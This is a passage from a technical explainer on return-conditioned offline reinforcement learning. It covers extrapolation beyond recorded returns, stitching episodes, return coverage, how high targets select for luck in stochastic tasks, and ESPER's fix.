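During evaluation, the target is M, with no extrapolation, on the assumption that the agent can repeat returns it has recently achieved. The cap on the return-to-go, described earlier, also helps keep the target within the range of the data. Without it, penalties could push a sensible target out of that range during the episode.

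### What networks do beyond the best recorded return

In offline learning the agent cannot try a command and learn from the result, so it cannot correct its errors on targets above the range of the data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested such targets on Decision Transformer and RvS, the plain network of Emmons and colleagues, using the three kinds of recordings of the Walker robot. On the medium and medium-expert recordings, RvS kept its performance when the target rose above the data. On medium-replay, where most episodes are poor, its achieved return rose with the target, peaked near the best recorded return and then fell sharply. Decision Transformer's return stayed level on all three.

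Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer's curve was level because the model was ignoring the return, not because transformers extrapolate better. A transformer can give a separate return token very little attention, so they tested their explanation by joining the return to the state in a single token at each step. Over ten training runs, this version's performance depended strongly on the target and degraded quickly once the target left the range of the data.

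This suggests that a network that responds strongly to the target return is easier to steer within the range of the data, but may also fail sooner outside it. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, which is designed to respond strongly to the return, may be an example, since it tracked targets poorly on HalfCheetah in the test where they went far above the recorded returns.

Nguyen and colleagues respond with two changes to training, which they call ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning. The first makes the network practise more on good episodes. It sorts episodes into groups by return and samples each group with a probability proportional to

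f / (f + λ) × exp(−|r − r*| / κ)

Here f is the share of episodes in the group, r is the group's average return and r* is the highest return in the data. The first factor, with λ = 0.01, reduces the weight of groups with very few episodes, so that a single outlier doesn't dominate training. The second factor favours groups with high returns. In one setting, κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile, so the second factor is 0.37 for a group at the 90th percentile and 0.05 for a group three times as far below the best return.

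The second change trains the network on targets above any return in the data. For each episode in the top 5%, the procedure adds a random positive amount to all the returns-to-go, large enough to raise the initial one to at least the recorded maximum. The network still learns to predict the recorded actions, so it learns to imitate the best episodes when given a target above the data.

Together, the changes raised performance on the D4RL robot tasks by 18% for RvS and 8% for Decision Transformer, without hand-picked targets. Nguyen and colleagues aimed only to keep performance from degrading when the target exceeds every return in the data, even if the achieved return no longer matches the target. Setting the target too high becomes safe, but all such targets have roughly the same effect.

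### A single state with an obvious trend

A model might still extrapolate correctly when the pattern in the data is simple. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up about the simplest case possible, with one state, a single number a as the action, and a reward of 1 − a². The data contain only actions more than 0.5 away from zero, so the best recorded reward is just under 0.75, while the best possible reward is 1, at a = 0. Within the data, actions closer to zero always earn more, and continuing that trend leads to the best action.

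Neither Decision Transformer nor a version in which a second model predicts the target found the better action in the gap between the recorded actions. The methods that succeeded used a critic, a network trained to predict the reward of an action. The critic fitted the smooth reward curve well enough to be useful in that gap. Lin and colleagues' own method leaves Decision Transformer's training unchanged. When the agent acts, the method moves Decision Transformer's proposed action a few small steps in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, then picks the candidate that the critic rates highest.

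The critic has an advantage because it learns to predict reward, so it can compare actions that aren't in the data. A return-conditioned policy learns only which recorded action went with which return. Lin and colleagues call the search for actions better than the recorded ones *state-level extrapolation*, and distinguish it from joining recorded actions into a better episode.

### Joining the good parts of different episodes

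The second kind, *stitching*, needs no unseen actions at all. Suppose that every episode has two steps and chance plays no part. In state S, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Both lead to state X, where action c earns 0 and action d earns 1. The recordings contain two kinds of episode, in equal numbers:

| Episode | Reward at S | Reward at X | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
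| b, then d | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best possible episode is a, then d, with a return of 2. Both steps are in the recordings, but never in the same episode. If a user asks for a return of 1, the policy picks a or b with equal probability. After a, the return-to-go is 0, which matches c, and after b it is 1, which matches d, so the user gets 1 either way. The policy's behaviour is undefined for a target of 2, because no recorded episode from S returned 2.

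*Dynamic programming*, the step-by-step calculation of values behind Q-learning, finds the answer from the same four transitions by working backwards from the end. At X, d earns 1 and c earns 0, so X is worth 1 to an agent that chooses well. At S, action a is then worth 1 + 1 = 2, and b is worth 0 + 1 = 1. These values don't depend on which episode each transition came from, whereas a return-to-go label adds up the rewards from that step to the end of its own episode. Action a has the label 1 only because c followed it in its episode.

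More recordings of the same two kinds of episode would not help. A neural network might still give a sensible action for the target 2, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching with trained networks. In their task, a point moves around a plane with a wall in it and earns reward only at a goal. In the easier dataset, some episodes start at the initial position and move up, and others start on the left and move to the goal. An agent that begins by moving up reaches places from which the other episodes continue to the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, but Decision Transformer failed completely. Its input includes the earlier steps, and every recorded episode that began with those steps had continued to the top of the plane.

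The harder dataset adds episodes that start at the initial position and move right, so moving up is no longer the most common first action. RvS failed on this dataset too. On the easier dataset, it had apparently only copied the most common behaviour when given a target it had never seen there, and that behaviour happened to lead somewhere useful. One of the two dynamic programming methods also struggled on the harder dataset.

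### How rare can the target be?

Even if the target return occurs in the data, it may occur too rarely to learn from. *Return coverage* is the probability that the behaviour policy produces the target return from a given state. With unlimited data and a deterministic environment, any coverage above zero is enough for the agent to achieve the target (see the previous section).

With limited data, the size of the coverage matters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the network trained on N episodes with the ideal policy that unlimited data would give. With constants left out, their result limits the shortfall in return to

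(C / α) × H² × [ (log |Π| / N)^(1/4) + √ε ]

H is the number of steps in an episode, with rewards between 0 and 1. α is the lowest return coverage over all states. C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits a state more often than the behaviour policy did. |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and ε is the error that remains even for the best of them. The first term shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. If the return becomes ten times rarer, the same guarantee needs 10,000 times as much data. This is an upper limit, and training may go much better, but in some cases rare returns do require that much data.

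Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which the environment has no randomness. The first action leads to either a good place or a bad one. In the good place, an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it keeps choosing the right action, which the behaviour policy does one time in ten. In the bad place, it earns only 0.5 per step, but the behaviour policy chooses the right action half the time. A return of k takes k right choices in the good place, which the behaviour policy makes with probability 0.1^k. In the bad place it takes 2k right choices, which the behaviour policy makes with probability 0.25^k.

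Raising the target makes the bad place look better, up to a target of H/2, the highest return possible there. At a target of 1, the bad place is 2.5 times as likely as the good place to have produced the return, and at a target of 5 it is about 98 times as likely. Only targets above H/2 favour the good place, and the behaviour policy reaches such a return in at most one episode in 10 to the power H/2, or one in ten billion for episodes of 20 steps. Dynamic programming needs only data that include the rewarding step in the good place, which occurs in about one episode in twenty.

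Asking for "at least" a given return doesn't remove the difficulty, because the data must still contain the rare high returns. The Atari results suggested that also training on low-return episodes can help somewhat. Dynamic programming has a weakness too, since its guarantees depend on assumptions about the value network that are harder to judge than the assumptions behind supervised learning.

The experiments follow the theory reasonably well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a random walk that drifts towards the top right of a plane with a goal in the middle, and gave the walk three different reward schemes:

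- *Dense*: 1 in the goal region, and gradually less with distance from it.
- *Sparse*: 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- *Ring of fire*: 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

Under the ring scheme, a walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any episode has a positive return. Neither RvS nor Decision Transformer learned to get one, although the researchers tried six targets from 0 to 300 for Decision Transformer. The sparse scheme was also difficult for both. Both did well with the dense scheme, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a stable value-based method. The behaviour in the data was the same under all three schemes and only the returns differed, so this is good evidence that coverage was the cause.

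On the D4RL benchmark, value-based methods beat return-conditioned ones on most datasets, and by the widest margin in mazes where a simulated ant has to combine parts of aimless runs. Return-conditioned methods did well on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where the behaviour was already good but there was too little data for one of the value-based methods to train stably. The value-based methods' performance recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

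### Writing learned values into the labels

One remedy is to calculate the values by dynamic programming and then use them as labels. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train conservative Q-learning on the recordings, then correct the returns-to-go with its estimates, and finally train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the corrected data. The correction works backwards through each episode:

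label at this step = reward + the larger of (label at the next step, value of the next state)

In the example with S and X, suppose the value function has learned that X is worth 1. In the episode "a, then c", the label at X is 0, as before, but the label at S becomes 1 + max(0, 1) = 2. In the episode "b, then d", both labels stay at 1. Now a target of 2 at S matches action a, which earns 1. The return-to-go is then 1, which matches action d, and the agent collects a total of 2.

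Using the larger of the recorded return and the conservative Q-learning estimate is safer because conservative Q-learning deliberately underestimates. If even its low estimate is above the recorded return, a higher return was probably possible. If the estimate is lower, the recorded return is kept. This matters most when rewards come late, because Q-learning has to pass information about them back one step at a time. When Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in the Hopper recordings to the last step, conservative Q-learning scored 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0 on the three datasets, while Decision Transformer scored 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5.

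Yamagata and colleagues tested stitching on a six-by-six grid, using a hundred episodes of random movement with a near-optimal one removed. Averaged over ten runs, conservative Q-learning scored 40.0, Decision Transformer 15.9 and the relabelled version of Decision Transformer 42.2. They report that the relabelled version also did consistently well in larger mazes and with delayed rewards, where one of the two original methods failed.

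Relabelling changes what the user's target return means. The 2 now beside action a is an estimate of what a better agent could earn after a, and no episode in the data earned it. Relabelling also removes some examples of poor play. An episode that began well and then went wrong used to be an example of how to get a low return, but its opening moves are now labelled with a high one. This may leave the model with fewer examples to learn from when a user wants a weak opponent.

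Memory also causes a difficulty, because Decision Transformer's input includes recent steps and a was always followed by c in the recordings. Even after relabelling, there is no example of "a, then X, with 1 still to collect", so the network has to generalise from the cases where b came first. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) addresses this by varying how much history the network receives at run time. It estimates the highest return that followed each possible length of history and keeps the length with the highest estimate. After a, the history "S, a, X" has only ever led to a return of 0, while X on its own has led to 1, so the agent drops the earlier steps and can choose d. If the history already belongs to a good episode, the agent keeps it.

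### Letting a model choose the target

Elastic Decision Transformer depends on an estimate of the best return available from the current state, and such an estimate can also replace the user's target. Lin and colleagues explain that a target should be high and should also occur in the data, and one number fixed at the start of an episode may not be both in every state the agent reaches.

Chen and colleagues had already tried this on a small problem, finding the shortest path through a network of 20 points. They trained the model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps, with a reward of −1 for each step until the walk reached the goal. At every point the model predicted a probability for each possible remaining return, and the researchers multiplied it by (11 − k) to the tenth power, where k is the number of steps in the path. This weight counts a two-step path about 357 times as much as a six-step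 one. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them were new combinations of pieces from different walks. They did not use this method in their other experiments.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) uses a similar method for a single model that plays many Atari games, whose recordings mix expert and poor play. At each step the model predicts how likely each return-to-go is. The procedure then adjusts these probabilities and draws a target from the result:

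new P(R) is proportional to P(R) × exp(κ × (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

*Lowest* and *highest* are the limits of the return, and κ sets how strongly to favour high returns. In the left-or-right example from the first section, the returns from the starting state were 0 (24%), 5 (48%), 10 (18%) and 20 (10%). With κ = 5, the probability of drawing 20 rises from 10% to 78%. A return to which the model gives zero probability keeps zero probability, however high it is, so the target remains near the data. Kumar and colleagues derived the same exponential weighting for improving on the behaviour policy. Here the model applies it at every step, and *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) contrasts this with the original Decision Transformer, where a human specifies the target.

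*Reinformer* (2024) predicts the highest return in the data directly, using *expectile regression*. Ordinary regression penalises guesses that are too high and too low equally, so its best guess is the average. Expectile regression gives weight m to errors where the guess was too low and 1 − m to errors where it was too high. At X, where the recorded returns are 0 and 1 in equal numbers, the best guess is m, which is 0.5 for ordinary regression and approaches 1 as m does. The best guess never exceeds the recorded maximum, because lowering a guess above that maximum would reduce every error.

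Choosing a new target in each state solves only half of the stitching problem. The table assumes a policy without memory and exact estimates throughout:

| Method | Action at S | Action at X after a | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 1 from the user, minus rewards | a or b, equally often | c | 1 |
| Highest recorded return in each state | a or b, equally often | d | 1.5 |
| Labels from learned values, target of 2 | a | d | 2 |

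At X, the highest recorded return is 1, and asking for it leads to d. At S, the highest recorded return is 1 after both a and b, so it gives no reason to prefer a. To know that a is better, the agent needs the value of X, and only dynamic programming carries that value back to S. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar history of these methods, in which Decision Transformer made offline learning look like sequence prediction and later work restored parts of reinforcement learning that sequence prediction lacked.

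The highest recorded return from a state can also be due to luck, in which case a model that always picks it will be too optimistic.

### Targets that nobody expects the agent to reach

Many users still set the target return by hand, often far too high. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on SlimDT, say that users generally start with a target above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the model towards better behaviour. They used targets of 7,200 for Hopper and 12,000 for HalfCheetah, twice those used by Chen and colleagues.

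An agent that starts with a target of 7,200 and collects 3,600 still has a return-to-go of 3,600 when the episode ends. In the recordings, the return-to-go always ends at zero, so towards the end of an episode the network receives a combination of state and return-to-go that never occurred in training. SlimDT still scored 99.4 on the medium Hopper recordings with this target. A network can do that only if it has learned to respond to very high numbers with its best behaviour, much as Nguyen and colleagues trained their networks to do on purpose.

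A target used this way has one useful value, which the user has to find by trial. Wang and colleagues note that performance suffers when the target is too high or too low. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah with targets of 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 and reported the best result. The target is then a setting to tune, like the learning rate. Nobody can measure how well returns track a target that no agent could reach.

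The network may still respond to lower targets. In Multi-Game Decision Transformers, the automatic choice of target affects only how the agent acts, not its training, so a user could switch it off and enter a target instead. Only a sweep over targets inside the recorded range would show whether the agent then achieves the return requested.

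## Why does asking for a high return select for luck?

Even a target well inside the recorded range can lead to bad decisions if chance affects the rewards. Training treats every episode as a correct example of how to get its return, but a high return may follow a bad decision that turned out well by chance. The part of a return that comes from chance rather than the agent's actions is *luck*.

### Two gambles and a sure reward

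Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with an environment that has a single decision between three actions:

- a0 pays 5 or −15 with equal probability, an average of −5.
- a1 pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, an average of −2.5.
- a2 always pays 1.

The best policy is always to take a2. Suppose the behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time. In 600 episodes, the returns would typically look like this:

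| | Return 5 | Return 1 | Return −6 | Return −15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Episodes with a1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Episodes with a2 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Average achieved return if the user asks for this | −5 | −0.17 | −2.5 | −5 |

The trained policy chooses actions in the proportions shown in the column for its target. All 100 episodes that returned 5 began with a0, so an agent asked for 5 always takes a0 and loses 5 on average. Of the 300 episodes that returned 1, a third began with a1 and the rest with a2. An agent asked for 1 therefore takes a1 a third of the time, and its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. No target makes the agent take a2 every time.

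Asking for the best return in the data produces the same policy as asking for the worst, because a0 is the only action that leads to either. Plain behaviour cloning averages −2.17 here, so asking for 5 does worse than ignoring returns. A threshold of "at least 1" doesn't help either, because it also includes the lucky episodes with a0, and the average falls to −1.38.

The size of the loss makes no difference. If losing with a0 returned −1,000,000 instead of −15, the policy for a target of 5 would still take a0 every time, because it is calculated only from the episodes that returned 5, and a0 won in all of them. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce that set of episodes in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat them as expert demonstrations.

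Better data reduce the harm when the target is modest. If the behaviour policy takes a2 80% of the time and each gamble 10%, a target of 1 leads to a1 only 6% of the time and the average return rises to 0.79, but a target of 5 still leads to a0 every time.

The data contain enough information to choose well. A value function learned from the same 600 episodes would estimate the average return after each action as −5, −2.5 and 1, so a2 would rank highest.

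### More data, luckier episodes

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which one action returns 100 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always chooses the first action and averages 1. Yang and colleagues call such a policy *inconsistent* with its input because its average return is far from the target.

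Asking for 10 would work, but a common rule is to ask for the highest return in the data, and this rule gets worse as the dataset grows. Suppose the behaviour policy takes each action half the time, so one episode in 200 returns 100 on average. A dataset of 100 episodes has about a 39% chance of containing such an episode. If it doesn't, the highest recorded return is 10 and the rule works. With 1,000 episodes the chance is above 99%, so the rule almost always leads to the long shot.

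Yang and colleagues trace the problem to not separating what the agent controls from what it doesn't. A good policy picks the action with the best average result over chance events. Conditioning on a high return favours both good actions and good luck, but at run time the agent can repeat only the actions.

Luck can also come from another player's behaviour. As *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out, a high return recorded in a game may be due to a weak opponent. An agent that copies the winning moves may lose to a stronger opponent.

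### What came before a return and what brings it about

The trained policy predicts which action usually came before the requested return, but the user wants the action that will produce it. In the training data, a0 came before every return of 5, yet taking a0 produces a return of 5 only 50% of the time.

In causal terms, this is the difference between *conditioning*, which means looking only at the recorded cases in which something happened, and *intervening*, which means making it happen and seeing what follows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how sequence models fail to distinguish the two.

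In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize worth 1 and the other holds a frog worth −1. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it. A sequence model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not where the prize was before the expert chose. Every recorded choice leads to a prize, so the model predicts a prize whichever box is opened. This prediction is correct as long as the expert is choosing.

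When the model then chooses a box itself, it picks at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. It still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. The expert's choice of box 1 was good evidence that the prize was there, because the expert knew where it was. The model's own choice is no evidence of where the prize is, but the model calculates its prediction as if the expert had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*.

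The same argument applies to goals and returns. A user chooses a target of 5, but the formula for the trained policy treats it as an observed return. Observing a return of 5 would be good evidence that the gamble had paid off, but entering 5 as a target doesn't change how often the gamble pays off.

The box game also shows that luck can be hard to spot from the returns. Every recorded episode returned 1, but an agent given a target of 1 still averages 0 if it doesn't know where the prize is, because it opens a box at random. For this agent, luck includes everything the expert knew that the agent cannot observe.

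Conditioning is harmless in this game if the agent can see where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues note that in many domains the observations are rich enough to reveal such facts, which limits the harm. No observation would help in the gambling example, because chance decides the outcome only after the agent has chosen.

### Chasing losses

In longer episodes, subtracting rewards from the target can make this problem worse. Suppose the gambling decision comes second and the first step is pure chance, with a reward of 0 or −4 at even odds. The user asks for a modest total of 1.

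If the first reward is 0, the return-to-go stays at 1 and the agent averages −0.17 on the gambling decision, as before. If the first reward is −4, the return-to-go rises to 5. In the recorded data, only a winning a0 collects 5 from there, so the agent takes a0 and loses 5 on average, on top of the 4 it has already lost. Over both cases it averages −4.58, whereas always taking a2 would average −1.

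The agent therefore takes its worst gamble just after bad luck, like a gambler trying to win back losses. Srivastava and colleagues had suggested that subtracting rewards helps an agent react to chance events. It does change how the agent behaves afterwards, but not necessarily for the better.

### Which goals can the agent reach every time?

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition. A *goal* here can be any fact about a finished episode, such as its return or its final state. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on it reaches it in every episode. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a network that fits them perfectly and a goal that occurs in the data. A goal is then consistently achievable if and only if, for every state and action,

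P(next state | state, action, goal reached) = P(next state | state, action)

In words, learning that an episode reached the goal must tell us nothing more about how the environment's random transitions turned out.

The "if" half is simple to prove. In each state, the trained policy chooses each action as often as the successful episodes did. If the random transitions in those episodes also occurred with their usual probabilities, running the policy reproduces the same mixture of episodes, all of which reached the goal. The state must include any history the goal depends on, such as the reward so far.

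A return of 5 does not meet the condition, because the state after a0 is a win half the time overall but always a win among the episodes that returned 5. "Take a2" would meet it, because knowing that an episode included a2 gives no information about how chance events turned out.

The "only if" half seems too strong as stated. Suppose the first step leads at random to a left or a right room, and in either room the agent can press a button for a reward of 1. The behaviour policy pressed it 90% of the time in the left room and 10% of the time in the right room. Of the episodes that returned 1, 90% went through the left room, so the condition fails. Yet a policy conditioned on a return of 1 presses the button in both rooms and succeeds every time. A random event prevents reliable success when it puts the goal out of reach, as a losing gamble does.

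The "if" half is the more useful one for anyone designing an agent, because it shows which goals are safe to ask for. Paster and colleagues rely on it in ESPER, their proposed fix.

### How much chance does it take?

The theorem concerns goals that an agent reaches every time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ask how far the average return can fall short of the target when the environment is nearly deterministic. They assume that each action in each state has one expected outcome, meaning a particular reward and next state, and that anything else happens with a probability of at most ε. As before, H is the number of steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and α is the return coverage, here only from the starting state. The program subtracts rewards from the target in the usual way. With unlimited data,

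target − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is 0, the agent achieves the target on average, as in the earlier result for deterministic environments. If ε is above 0, the bound on the shortfall depends mostly on the ratio of ε to α. For episodes of 10 steps in which something unexpected happens at one step in a thousand, the bound is 1.2 for a target that the behaviour policy reaches 10% of the time. For a target that it reaches 1% of the time, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10.

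A common return probably came from ordinary behaviour, but a return about as rare as a lucky accident may well have come from one. High returns are usually rare in a mixed dataset, so asking for them selects for luck more than asking for typical returns does.

The limit is also uninformative in long episodes unless unexpected outcomes are very rare. With 1,000 steps and a return coverage of 10%, they must be rarer than about one in 12,000 steps. This is a worst case, and the loss will be smaller in many environments. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct one-step examples in which the loss is large. The examples below set ε to 0.1.

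In one example, a safe action always pays 0.9, a risky action pays 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0, and the behaviour policy takes each half the time. With a target of 1, the agent always chooses the risky action, because only that action ever paid 1, and it averages 0.1. With a target of 0.9, it always chooses the safe action and gets 0.9. But the user has to know to ask for less than the highest return in the data, which means recognising from the data alone that the 1s were luck.

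In the other example, every reward is 0 or 1. A good action wins 90% of the time, but the behaviour policy takes it in only 10% of episodes. A bad action wins 10% of the time, and the behaviour policy takes it in the other 90%. In 100 episodes:

| Action | Episodes | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Bad | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Half of all wins in the data came from the bad action, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes the bad action half the time and wins 50% of its episodes. That is better than the behaviour policy's 18% but far below the 90% it would win by always taking the good action. Changing the target does not help, because the only other return in the data is 0, and asking for it almost always leads to the bad action.

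Making the environment more predictable doesn't necessarily help. If the good action wins 99% of the time and the bad one 1%, and the behaviour policy takes the good one in only 1% of episodes, the two actions again produce equal numbers of wins. The agent therefore still wins only half its episodes, and the gap to the best policy grows from 40 to 49 percentage points.

### Connect Four and 2048

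To see whether trained networks fail in the same way, Paster and colleagues built three offline tasks with chance in them. One was the gambling example, with 100,000 recorded steps of random choices. The other two were games:

- *Connect Four*: two players take turns to drop tiles into columns, and four in a row wins. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. The million recorded steps came from a mixture of a mostly sensible player that sometimes moved at random and a player that always used the rightmost column.
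- *2048*: the player slides numbered tiles so that equal ones merge, and the game adds new tiles at random. In this simplified version the agent gets 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The five million recorded steps came from a mixture of a random player and a trained expert.

In Connect Four, the player that always uses the rightmost column presumably wins when the opponent doesn't block it. These wins are mostly luck, but they have the same label, 1, as wins through good play. In 2048, any games the random player happened to win also count as examples of success.

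For return conditioning, Paster and colleagues used the plain network of Emmons and colleagues and tuned the target for the best performance. The table gives average returns over three training runs. The highest possible average is 1 on every task.

| Task | Return-conditioned network | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

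The gambling score is close to the −0.17 predicted for the best target, and the difference is well within the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 0.27). In Connect Four, a return of 0.2 means winning about 60% of games. Conservative Q-learning did clearly better with the same recordings, so they contained enough information for better play.

Paster and colleagues trained the return-conditioned network on between 5% and 100% of the five million frames, and its performance did not improve with more data. Unlike the shortage of high returns in the previous section, this failure can't be fixed with enough data, because even unlimited data would give the wrong policy. Extra recordings only bring the network closer to that policy.

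Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the problem, and a dataset with a player that always uses one column is not typical. The results therefore show that real networks make this mistake, but not how often it would matter in practice. A transformer with memory might do better in the games, because earlier moves could reveal which of the two recorded players it is continuing, but in the gambling example it would have no history to use.

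### Why the usual benchmarks hid the problem

Simulated robots and Atari games, the standard tests for return-conditioned methods, are deterministic or nearly so, so an agent can do well by repeating a sequence of actions that once worked. None of the benchmark tasks Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran has random transitions. The robots may start from slightly different positions, but the theory allows for this because the agent observes its starting state before acting.

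Srivastava and colleagues' earlier finding that mild randomness did little harm is also compatible with the theory. They asked for the average return of the best recent episodes, which is a less extreme target than the return of the single best one. Many practical tasks involve more randomness than their tests did. Paster and colleagues give conversation, driving and navigating unknown surroundings as examples.

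A recent comparison in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses a task with chance at every step, small enough to compute the best possible policy exactly. A retailer has 30 units of perishable stock and sets a price from 1 to 10 in each of 20 periods. Demand depends on the price and on a market condition that changes at random, and the number of units sold is random too. Each method learned from 500 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions:

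| Method | Share of the best possible return |
|---|---|
| RvS (return-conditioned plain network) | 97.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 92.6% |

Return conditioning did no harm here, but it barely helped. The gap between RvS and cloning is within the statistical error. The survey describes both return-conditioned methods as better than cloning, but in its table Decision Transformer is half a point worse.

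The two return-conditioned agents collected about 187 and 185 when asked for about 184. Plain cloning, which has no target, collected 186, so the close match doesn't show that the target steered the agents. The recorded prices were already close to the best ones, so there was little for the target to change. The target was also about what a good policy earns on average, rather than a lucky extreme, and good and bad luck partly cancel out over 20 periods.

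The survey repeated the experiment with prices that were 90% random. Cloning still earned between 95% and 97% of the best possible return, since the most common price in each situation was still a good one. RvS and Decision Transformer fell to 86%. The survey attributes the drop to a lack of support in the recorded data for the requested returns. Lucky demand may also have contributed, since random pricing adds episodes in which a poor price met strong demand, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

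## What must the number stand for if it is to predict performance?

Ordinary return conditioning labels each recorded action with the return that happened to follow it. In the gambling example, this gives a0 the label 5 in half of its episodes and −15 in the other half, although the agent did the same thing each time. The repairs replace this label with one that depends only on what the agent did. Every episode with a0 then gets the same label, and the natural choice is the average of their returns, −5. Episodes with a1 get −2.5 and episodes with a2 get 1. An agent asked for 1 now always takes a2 and collects 1.

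Grouping episodes by behaviour is easy when each episode is a single action. In a longer task, every episode may be different, so a method needs a way to decide which ones count as the same behaviour.

### Sorting episodes by behaviour

Paster and colleagues proposed a method called ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations, which learns the sorting from data. It has three phases:

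1. Sort the episodes into clusters that reveal something about the agent's actions but nothing about how chance events turned out.
2. Average the returns within each cluster.
3. Train an ordinary return-conditioned policy with these averages as the labels.

The first phase trains three networks. A clustering network takes in the states and actions of an episode and assigns it to a cluster. An action predictor estimates each recorded action from the state and the cluster. A transition predictor estimates the next state from the current state, the action and the cluster. The first two networks train together to minimise

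β_act × (error in predicting actions) − β_adv × (error in predicting next states)

where the two weights β set the balance. The transition predictor trains in alternation with them, and it only minimises its own error. The two sides therefore compete. If the cluster contains a clue about a chance event, the transition predictor learns to use it, and the clustering network then changes its assignments to remove the clue. This is why the phase is called adversarial.

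The competition alone has a trivial solution, which is to put every episode in one cluster. The action error rules this out, because a single cluster gives no help in predicting actions. The gambling example shows how the two terms work together. Paster and colleagues set β_act to 0.01 and β_adv to 1 for this task, and the table assumes that both predictors are as good as they can be (errors are negative logarithms of probabilities):

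| Clusters | Action error | Next-state error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all episodes | 1.10 | 0.46 | −0.451 |
| One for each action | 0 | 0.46 | −0.462 |
| One for each action and outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One cluster for each action gives the lowest loss, and this is the sorting we want. But a single cluster's loss is only slightly higher, so the balance between the weights matters. Paster and colleagues tuned β_act and the number of clusters separately for each task and call these the most important settings.

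In the second phase, a fourth network predicts the return from the cluster. It minimises squared error, so its best prediction is the cluster's average return. In longer tasks, it predicts the return from each step to the end of the episode, so every step gets its own label. The third phase changes only the labels used to train the policy.

In a deterministic environment, the state and action already determine the next state, so the cluster cannot add information about it. Each episode can then have its own cluster and keep its own return, which makes ESPER the same as ordinary return conditioning. Consistent with this, ESPER averaged 64.2 on the nine D4RL robot datasets and Decision Transformer averaged 62.7.

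### How well ESPER's number predicts the result

These are the average returns on the three tasks with chance in them, when both ESPER and the return-conditioned agent use a transformer:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER did as well with a plain network as with a transformer. The 0.80 for Decision Transformer on Connect Four is doubtful, because the text of the same paper gives the best return-conditioned result as 0.2, and the plain network scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher in either case.

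Connect Four illustrates why the averages help. Half of the recorded games came from the player that always uses the rightmost column. Return conditioning gives that player's lucky wins the same label as sound ones. ESPER can put that player's games in a separate cluster, where the many losses lower the average return used as the label.

ESPER also followed its targets more closely than the return-conditioned agent. In the gambling task, ESPER could achieve average returns from −5 to 1, whereas the return-conditioned agent's results had little relation to its target. In Connect Four, ESPER won or lost as asked. In 2048, its win rate followed the target from about 30% to 80%, and the labels it learned matched the skill of the two players in the data. With more recorded data, its results came closer to the target.

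Paster and colleagues also checked that the agents did badly because their clusters contained information about luck. They trained several agents on the gambling task with different settings. The agents did worse when their clusters let the transition predictor reach a low error, which was possible only if the clusters revealed how the gamble had ended.

None of these tasks gives rewards along the way, so they don't show a problem that can arise when the target is updated after each reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent trained on relabelled returns may be given return-to-go values at run time that match none of its labels. In the previous section's two-step example, the first reward is 0 or −4 by chance and the gambling decision comes second. Always taking a2 averages −1 over both steps, so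 a user might ask for −1. At the second step the label for a2 is 1, but if the program subtracts the actual first reward from the target, the return-to-go is either −1 or 3. Subtracting the *average* first reward, −2, would give the right number, but that requires a model that predicts rewards.

### A learned code in place of the number

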